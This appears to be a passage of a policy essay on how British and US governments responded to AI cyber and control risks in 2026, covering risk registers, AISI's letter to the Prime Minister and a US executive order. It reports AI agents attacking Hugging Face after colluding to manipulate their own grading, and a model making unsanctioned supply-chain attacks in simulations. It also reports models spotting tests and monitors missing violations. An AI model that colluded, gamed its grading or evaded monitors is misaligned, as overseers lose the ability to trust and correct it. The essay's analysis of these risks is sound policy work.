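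The lead time for planning the downstream upgrades has also grown, from five years to between 10 and 15, while the deadline is still 2040. If planning has to finish by then, it must start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Lead times are forecasts, and a department that has never carried out a measure should expect its first estimate of the lead time to be too short.

The Thames plan has a check every five years, which is a sixth to a quarter of its 20-to-30-year lead time. For an AI defence with an 18-month lead time, the same proportion means a check every three to four and a half months. AI planners also have to deal with attackers who react to defences, a problem flood planners don't have.

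A plan for water companies could start with security guidance and practice in running pumps by hand. If an open-weight model reached the agreed score, the government would pay for round-the-clock monitoring. If later tests showed that models could regularly evade such monitoring, the government would stop expanding it and instead disconnect control systems from the internet. Officials would agree on these steps, and the budget for each, before either condition was met.

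Exercises show whether such a plan would work. Britain's Exercise PEGASUS, its largest pandemic exercise, brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. The Cabinet Office says the early findings fed into a pandemic strategy in March 2026. In an AI exercise, organisers could announce that a model has reached a trigger and ask each department to start its agreed measure. They would soon learn whether the money was available and the supplier could deliver on time.

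An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. Before Covid-19, Britain based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. Organisers of AI exercises should therefore vary the type of attack, and sometimes have the first warning come from a hospital instead of a testing institute.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Even with good triggers, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. A government that waits until AI has clearly caused serious harm may act too late to stop the disaster it wanted to prevent, but acting on the first worrying test may lead it to spend heavily or restrict useful technology because of a danger that never appears.

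Supporters of early action can point out that most forecasts of AI test scores have predicted slower progress than occurred, and that some choices are irreversible. A government that waits for proof of harm from an open-weight model can no longer prevent its release. Skilled people also take time to find, and a government cannot train more security responders in the month it needs them. Lambert (2026) noted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that responders were under strain after researchers disclosed a run of critical software flaws in October 2026.

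Lambert thought the strain looked "like the system working", because more people and money were going into fixing the flaws. That supports the case for waiting, which is that societies adapt and early rules may prevent harm that people would have prevented anyway. New models also appear every few weeks, so a short wait provides more evidence about AI than it would about most risks.

Needless restrictions also do harm. AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to a supplier, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers, including some at AISI, need access to the weights for certain experiments. A national restriction would also do little about models published by foreign developers, and local defenders would lose tools that attackers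 still had. Officials who later lifted the restriction would risk being blamed for the next attack.

Whether to act now depends heavily on the stakes, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the chance that serious harm occurs before a measure started later could prevent it, B the loss the measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Acting now is worthwhile if p × B is greater than C. The figures below are invented.

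| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Acting pays if the chance is above | Act at a 20% chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups for hospitals | £20 million | £1 billion | 2% | Yes |
| Constant monitoring at water companies | £100 million | £1 billion | 10% | Yes |
| Restricting open-weight models to prevent moderate attacks | £2 billion | £4 billion | 50% | No |
| Restricting open-weight models to prevent a catastrophe | £2 billion | £40 billion | 5% | Yes |

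The last two rows describe the same restriction at the same cost, but the answers are opposite because the assumed loss is ten times larger in one of them. A critic could fairly object that this lets officials justify almost any restriction by imagining a bad enough disaster.

The best protection against that is to estimate how much of the loss the measure would prevent. If attackers could download similar models from abroad, the restriction might prevent only 5% of a £40 billion loss, or £2 billion, which would barely cover its cost even if the attack were certain. A restriction that several major countries adopted together might prevent much more.

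Officials can also take a middle course between full action and delay by paying for design work, legal drafting and contracts now and leaving the expensive part until later. Suppose an ability is three doublings away and the doubling time is five months, which puts it 15 months off. If the early work cuts the remaining lead time from 18 months to 12, the government can wait three more months before committing to the expensive part. Waiting makes sense only if the new evidence could change the decision and the measure would still be ready in time.

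Governments usually have a stronger case for acting early on preparation that also helps against ordinary attacks, because it takes little evidence to justify. Restrictions should require better evidence, including evidence that they would work. The hardest case is the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Delaying the release by a few weeks for testing may be easier to justify than a ban, because a delay is much less burdensome and the government can still allow or ban the release afterwards.

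### AI in national risk registers

Measures that involve many departments have to compete with plans for floods, pandemics and power cuts. In Britain, officials compare these risks in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a version as the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department, which assesses it and makes sure somebody has planned a response.

AI appears in the National Risk Register mainly as a factor that makes other risks worse. The July 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked the additions to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Treating AI this way keeps much of an emergency plan useful as the technology changes. If attackers cut off a town's water, for example,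 residents need bottled water whether or not the attackers used AI.

It works less well for dangers that come from AI systems themselves. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at DSIT covered loss of control. Chronic risks are long-running problems that governments usually handle through policy, while acute risks may need an emergency response. The Cabinet Office had acknowledged in 2023 that AI had implications for both.

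Later events make the chronic label look incomplete. In September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement. Governments need a telephone number and a team on call for incidents that unfold in hours, as well as a long-term policy.

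The register's scoring periods, two years for malicious acts and five for accidents, don't fit such incidents well either. An AI agent that attacks a company without anyone's instruction looks more like an accident, which would be scored over five years. But if time horizons double every five months, they would grow about 4,000-fold in that period, and nobody can usefully estimate likelihood across such a change. Two years is more manageable, provided that assessors base the worst case on the models expected at the end of the period.

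The register's likelihood bands are coarse too. The second-highest runs from about 5% to 25%, so a risk could become four times as likely and keep the same score.

An assessment that officials renew every year or two goes stale because one of its main inputs, attackers' capability, changes quickly. The 2023 register relied on an assessment finished in 2022. The government has since moved to a rolling process, with updates several times a year, according to Professional Security's *What experts say about risks*. But the public editions of January 2025 and July 2026 were 18 months apart. In that time, a time horizon grows about 12-fold if it doubles every five months and 32-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing its assessment method, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, but won't introduce the changes until 2027.

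Governments can update the assessment more often without repeating all of it. Of the factors that assessors weigh for malicious acts, AI changes attackers' capability fastest. A strategic awareness team could therefore send new capability estimates to the departments responsible for water, health and energy each time the measured time horizon doubled, or every four months if the tests had stopped giving clear results. Each department would then check whether its worst-case scenario was still severe enough and whether its defences would still be ready in time.

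## The United Kingdom in 2026: from test results to a Cabinet committee

Between September and December 2026, the British government went from telling Parliament about incidents with AI agents to creating a Cabinet committee on AI. AISI supplied evidence at almost every step. Evidence also came from AI companies, MPs and an attack on a government department, so it is hard to say how much difference AISI's work made.

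### The September statement

In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee in Parliament, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The letter is on the UK Parliament website.

Three days later Narayan made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314), which puts information on the official record without a debate. He cited AISI's trend in models' cyber skills and the summer's incidents, in which AI agents did things they had not been asked to do. Together these were evidence that models were both skilled and sometimes disobedient. The combination matters because a model that hacks well but follows instructions is mainly dangerous in the wrong hands, and a disobedient agent with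 few skills can do little damage.

Ministers had used AISI's cyber results before. In an open letter in April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the UK government told business leaders that AISI had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any other it had assessed. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reported AISI's finding somewhat inaccurately, as model capabilities "doubling every 4 months". AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, and it covered only the length of cyber tasks. If the 4 was rounded from 4.7, the rounding raised the implied growth from about sixfold a year to eightfold.

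On 28 September, AISI added evidence about the summer's incidents, in which some agents had carried out supply-chain attacks. These attacks reach a target through software or services it relies on. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation, then checked whether it attacked anything outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

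The testers had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and a model might behave differently in a simulation than on a real network. But unlike the incidents, the test let ministers compare successive models under the same conditions.

### The October measures

The government announced its response on 12 October, in Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

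| Measure | Evidence or reason behind it | What the government committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in government cyber defence | Two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities | Extend the programme |
| Reporting of near misses | Lessons from one incident could prevent the next | Look at how to identify and report them |
| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Hospitals and utilities face new risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight | Explore stronger rules |
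| Planning for incidents with AI agents | Such incidents could spread faster and further than others | Work out a response, through AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre |

Only the first row records a decision to act immediately, and that decision had the most direct evidence. But the number of vulnerabilities found is a weak measure of success. A thousand minor flaws may matter less than one that lets an attacker read tax records, and the government's existing tools might have found some of the flaws anyway. A department deciding whether to join the programme should ask how many of the flaws were serious and how long staff took to fix them.

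The other three commitments were to study a problem. That was reasonable for near misses, which officials first have to define. Suppose an agent tries to open a hospital's patient records and fails because it lacks a password. The hospital may never notice, and the agent's developer has little reason to report the attempt voluntarily. A reporting rule therefore has to specify who must look for such events as well as who must report them. The government left those details to talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to comply.

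Narayan's language was stronger than the measures. He said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent healthcare breach in Australia (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He also told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no law required them to comply.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

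The AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November, and his office published the four-page letter the next day.

Its first subject is AI that helps to build AI. AISI told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). It was "highly uncertain" whether AI could go on to build better AI with no human involvement, which AISI calls recursive self-improvement. But that prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

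Much of the evidence for this came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter, lists the main figures. OpenAI reported that its researchers directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day they worked, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AISI also cited METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up.

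These figures show a rapid change in how the companies work, but they are a weaker measure of results. A researcher can give ten agents the same problem and throw away nine answers, and all ten count towards the hours. Anthropic's 26% depends on what the company means by leading a piece of research. AISI's *Technical primer*, a background paper published with the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

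The second subject is safety. AISI wrote that current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. This means that nobody has shown the techniques will work, not that they will fail, though the letter gives reasons to doubt that they will work.

One problem is the volume of work to check. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and automated monitoring had flagged about 100,000 records of their activity. People reviewed around 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If 1% of the flagged records showed a real problem and reviewers picked at random, they would have about a 60% chance of missing all 1,000 cases. Reviewers presumably pick more carefully than that, so the risk of missing real problems depends on how well they choose.

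The letter also casts doubt on whether companies could use AI to check the rest. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because it accepted the justifications given there. GPT-6.2 Astra also recognised 85% of AISI's test runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

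The Hugging Face attack showed what poor oversight can lead to. ai-monitor reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own grading. Around 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

### How the letter words its uncertainty

AISI's central judgement was that if development stayed "on the current course", AI "could advance faster" than people's ability to supervise and control it, though AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

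The phrase "on the current course" usefully makes clear that the forecast assumes nobody changes direction. But "could" gives no probability, so a reader who put the chance at 10% and one who put it at 70% could both agree with the sentence. The judgement also has no date, so nobody will be able to say later whether it was right. And it puts likelihood and confidence in one sentence, which the American standards for intelligence analysts forbid.

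A clearer version, with invented numbers, might read: "It is a realistic possibility (40–50%) that by the end of 2027 at least one company will be unable to oversee most of its AI research. Our confidence is low, because we rely on figures the companies chose to share." AISI may have avoided numbers because the press would have quoted a percentage without its caveats, but it could have put the estimate in a private note.

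AISI's caveats began to disappear within hours. Burnham read its phrase "highly uncertain" aloud to MPs, but in the quotation his office released, he said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". ABC News' headline, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), implied that the world had already reached it.

### What Burnham announced on 30 November

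Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and question the Prime Minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, had asked about companies that use AI to improve AI.

The main institutional change was a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who settle questions that affect more than one department. This one could decide in advance which department pays for a protective measure and who must act when a test result passes an agreed threshold. It cannot give ministers powers over AI developers that Parliament has not granted.

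Burnham also wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
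- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain cannot yet guarantee the third principle at home, because AISI needs companies' consent to test their models and the government has not passed the frontier AI law it promised in 2024. Agreement abroad will also be difficult. The United States declined to back the latest International AI Safety Report, and in September it asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

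AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This is a notable change, because AISI's founding paper ruled out the institute deciding what regulation should be. If AISI helps to write the standards and then tests models against them, another body should check whether the standards are any good.

Burnham's office cited £500 million from the recent Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million must cover tests of frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not divide the sum among these uses, so it does not show whether AISI's budget will grow.

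The government also responded to a cyberattack that had forced Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) services offline the week before. Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but its new rules would not automatically have covered DWP. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the rules should apply to government services.

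### The first days of December

AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. Constantin reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded within days by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The April letter also gave public advice within days of a test.

MPs had less success obtaining the evidence on AI research. On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Parliament therefore has to judge one of the most important claims in AISI's letter without seeing much of the evidence for it.

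The government has promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, with better defences for businesses and the public. It had not published the plan by 5 December. The plan's lead times will deserve as much attention as its funding.

### How much credit AISI can take

The Prime Minister was already acting on AI before he received AISI's letter. The Budget money came earlier, and so did the plan to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, which Byrne mentioned in his question as something Burnham had already announced. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. He received the letter on Sunday and announced the committee on Monday, which left too little time to design a policy in response to the letter.

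But AISI had also been talking to Burnham in the days before it wrote the letter. The letter may have been a public record of advice he had already heard, in which case the institute's influence began before the letter was written.

Others had also been pressing the government on AI. In September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, questioned Burnham about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. An Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had just put the chance of AI posing a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In November Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. Byrne wrote that his committee's report, published a fortnight before the hearing, had set out many of the principles Burnham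 adopted.

The table gives a rough judgement of AISI's part in each decision, based on the timing and on the evidence ministers cited.

| Decision | Other pressures | AISI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter to businesses, April | Anthropic's announcement of Mythos | Large |
| Planning for agent incidents, October | The summer's incidents and questions from MPs | Moderate |
| £500 million in the Budget | Growing cyber threats | Unclear, but the letter came too late to affect it |
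| Reviews of departments' cyber defences | The DWP attack | Small |
| AI Cabinet Committee | Talks with company heads, MPs, the DWP attack | Moderate |
| Public warning about AI that builds AI | METR's report and the companies' own figures | Large |
| Advice to reassess resilience, December | Recent cyberattacks | Large |

AISI mainly influenced what the government said and how soon. Its influence on spending and law is much harder to find. Even the warning about AI research might have come without AISI, since METR and the companies had published many of the figures. But Amodei and Hassabis run companies with an interest in how governments respond, so a prime minister needs someone with no financial stake in those companies to judge whether the two men's claims are credible. Providing that judgement may have been AISI's most valuable service in November.

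AISI has an interest in being seen as important, though, and the response gave it new work on international standards and a role in helping other countries. AISI partly addressed this concern by publishing the letter's main uncertainties and the reasons why progress might slow.

### Too weak or too alarmed

Campaigners had been asking for stronger action since the summer. In July, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, urged Burnham's new government to prepare for the possibility that even developers could not reliably control the most advanced systems. On 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state by calling for immediate pressure on the companies. Brakel is director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns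 on AI risk.

By that standard, the November response falls well short. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but he announced neither a limit on how they use AI in research nor the "power to stop" that Byrne's committee had found missing. ai-monitor compares voluntary commitments to a blunt sword, and argues that rules that apply only when a product is released don't cover the months in which companies use their best models internally.

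The opposite criticism is that Burnham raised the alarm on thin evidence. Tadepalli's analysis suggests that extra computing power, rather than AI, may explain more than half of the speed-up at Anthropic. Burnham's office linked the DWP attack to AI provisionally, based on the attack's speed and nature, while investigations were still under way. Skilled criminals with ordinary tools can also work quickly. Burnham said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but part of the increase could come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. He told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

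This criticism applies more to the warning than to the measures. Better cyber defences and plans for agent incidents are worth having even if AI never improves itself without people. The complaint that the response was too weak is harder to answer, because the government's timetable does not match its own warning. Burnham wants an agreement at a summit in November 2027, although he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. If growth continues at METR's latest rate, models will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long by then.

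## The United States in 2026: from a model's cyber skills to a classified benchmark

British ministers decide how to respond to a test result after they receive it. In June 2026 the United States tried to settle part of the procedure in advance with Executive Order 14409, which tells officials to build a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and set a threshold score. If a model scores above the threshold, its developer can let the government examine the model before release.

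### From Mythos to the June order

Until 2026 the Trump administration's AI policy was mostly to remove rules. Even the White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists canceling the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, made that position harder to hold. Trump signed the order eight weeks after the announcement. It does not name the model, but it focuses on the skills that had made Mythos notable. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. Officials had argued for months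 about how to respond, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

Trump nearly signed an AI executive order on 21 May. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited AI executives. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

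Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it on 2 June. BGR calls the final order "scaled-back", and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models, while the final order asks for about 30. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Officials may have shortened the access period before that draft, or this may have been one of the few changes made after it.

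### How the order works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with five steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps to defend civilian networks.
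2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
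5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. News reports often count from the public release instead, which may be later. For example, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, and outside organisations got it about six weeks later. With a 30-day window, the government could have started testing around 8 March, about 12 days after the staff had the model. A 90-day window would have opened in early January, so officials could have had the model as soon as Anthropic did.

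The order also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, led by the Treasury. Without coordination, ten banks might use AI to scan the same free software library and all report the same flaw, leaving the library's two volunteer maintainers with ten reports to check, perhaps mixed with dozens of false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to repair first. This could shorten the time defenders need to prepare, while early access to models gives them more warning. But a central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to thieves, and companies may hesitate to contribute because the NSA, which advises on the clearinghouse, also uses software flaws to spy.

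| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Directives and guidance to protect civilian government systems, and easier access to cyber tools for bodies such as rural hospitals | CISA | 2 July |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Search for grant money to support AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| Wider hiring of cyber specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
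| Classified benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The White House said it had finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). That does not establish whether the benchmark or the clearinghouse was ready. The order does not require anyone to publish results or report to Congress, so outsiders have few ways to check.

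### The unpublished framework

The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and on 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies.

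Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies review the models. Under the framework, companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible. Officials therefore test nearly the same version that customers will use, but they see it late, when a delay would cost the company most.

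During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees face limits on using it. This partly addresses the risk from companies' internal use of models, which most oversight proposals ignore. But staff may have been using a model for weeks by the time it is nearly ready to launch. The limits also give a company a reason to submit a model late or for only a few days, since it would otherwise lose its best research tool for a month.

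Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Chinese developers probably wouldn't submit their models anyway, and CAISI already tests those models after release. The omission matters more for American open-weight developers, because nobody can recall their models if a problem appears later.

The government intervened before the framework was in place. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which "effectively took" them off the market until the company had improved their security, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It then worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cyber model later that month. Developers would have had the export controls in mind when deciding whether to volunteer.

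### CAISI's part

The order gives CAISI no leading role and names its parent, NIST, only as a body to consult through the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, while the NSA's director makes the decisions based on the classified benchmark. The United States therefore has two channels of testing, and the classified one determines which models count as covered.

CAISI had access to models well before the order. Its predecessor's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.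 For tests that need secret knowledge, CAISI can draw on the TRAINS taskforce, which by May included people from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Public documents show only part of this work. NIST's list of the centre's publications has five entries on Chinese models since mid-2025, covering two generations of DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which the centre evaluated jointly with AISI. Tests of unreleased American models would appear there only if the centre chose to publish them, so five is the minimum number of evaluations.

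CAISI has published some work since mid-August, although the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). NIST's list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and the centre has since issued draft guidance on evaluations and advice on handling incidents during training and testing. But the list's 2026 model assessments are all of Chinese models, so an American hospital cannot read its government's view of the stronger American models that criminals might misuse.

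CAISI also works on subjects that the June order leaves out. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), in October the company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

The centre has few resources for such a wide remit. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's head has been acting director since, so a company negotiating access in 2026 could have dealt with three leaders in four months.

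The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. Around April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, as with AISI's move to the Cabinet Office. But AISI still publishes results on leading American models, so outsiders are more likely to notice if its reports become gentler.

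### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change makes briefings harder to read, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. "SI risk" in an American memo could now mean anything from a faulty chatbot to the loss of human control.

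The same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) and to keep the models from hacking other systems. An independent auditor will assess the controls, and a committee of each company's board will review the audit reports. Some companies were already taking such steps or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

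Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The audits could produce useful evidence about capabilities, but under the reported terms that evidence goes to the companies' boards. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord, but by November his administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies.

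On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Carter also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

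Clayton's appointment gives an intelligence chief a leading role in domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) observed in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. It could also let the classified benchmark's results reach the president more directly, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But Clayton is now responsible for both intelligence assessment and policy, which intelligence services usually try to keep separate.

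*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that two weeks after the force was created, it was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. The White House has separately asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risks.

| Arrangement | Who tracks capabilities | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | CAISI, with help from other agencies | US officials, and the public in some cases |
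| Executive Order 14409, June | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | The agencies involved, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Industry accord, September | Companies and their auditors | A committee of each company's board |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | No new testing announced | Trump and his chief of staff |

### What the design gets right and leaves out

The order's main strength is that it gives officials a process they can reuse for each new model. It specifies the kind of test, requires a threshold and makes one person responsible for the decision.

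But the order lacks the second half of a good trigger, a statement of who must act and what they must do. Even if the NSA's director finds a model far above the threshold, the developer can decline to share it. If the developer shares it and the testers find something alarming, the order does not specify what happens next. Officials would have to negotiate with the company or use some other power, as they did in June with export controls.

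The benchmark also measures only cyber skills. A model could stay below the threshold and still help someone make a chemical weapon, or greatly speed up AI research. There was a case for starting with cyber, because tests there give clear results and models had improved quickly. But officials might assume that a model that isn't covered isn't dangerous. They could add other benchmarks later, but the order does not require any.

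Secrecy helps the benchmark because developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen, and attackers learn less about which skills the government fears. This argument is much weaker for the framework, which concerns procedure. The government could publish how long reviews last, or what happens to a submitted model, without revealing any test questions. Because both documents are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials raised the threshold after a popular model crossed it, or compare the government's judgement with AISI's published results.

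### The argument over a voluntary scheme

The administration's main reason for relying on consent is that regulation would slow American companies. The order attributes the country's lead in AI to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and says that working closely with industry will get secure technology into use quickly. Vance made a similar case for cooperation when the White House presented the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also argued that AI models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to examine them. That difficulty is a better reason to hire skilled testers than to let companies check themselves, and AISI and METR have shown that outsiders can learn a lot.

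Speed is the more persuasive argument. The administration had a framework 60 days after the order, while Congress was deadlocked on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier congressional task force obsolete. A law that fixed a particular test could also become obsolete, though Congress could instead require developers to submit models and let an agency update the test.

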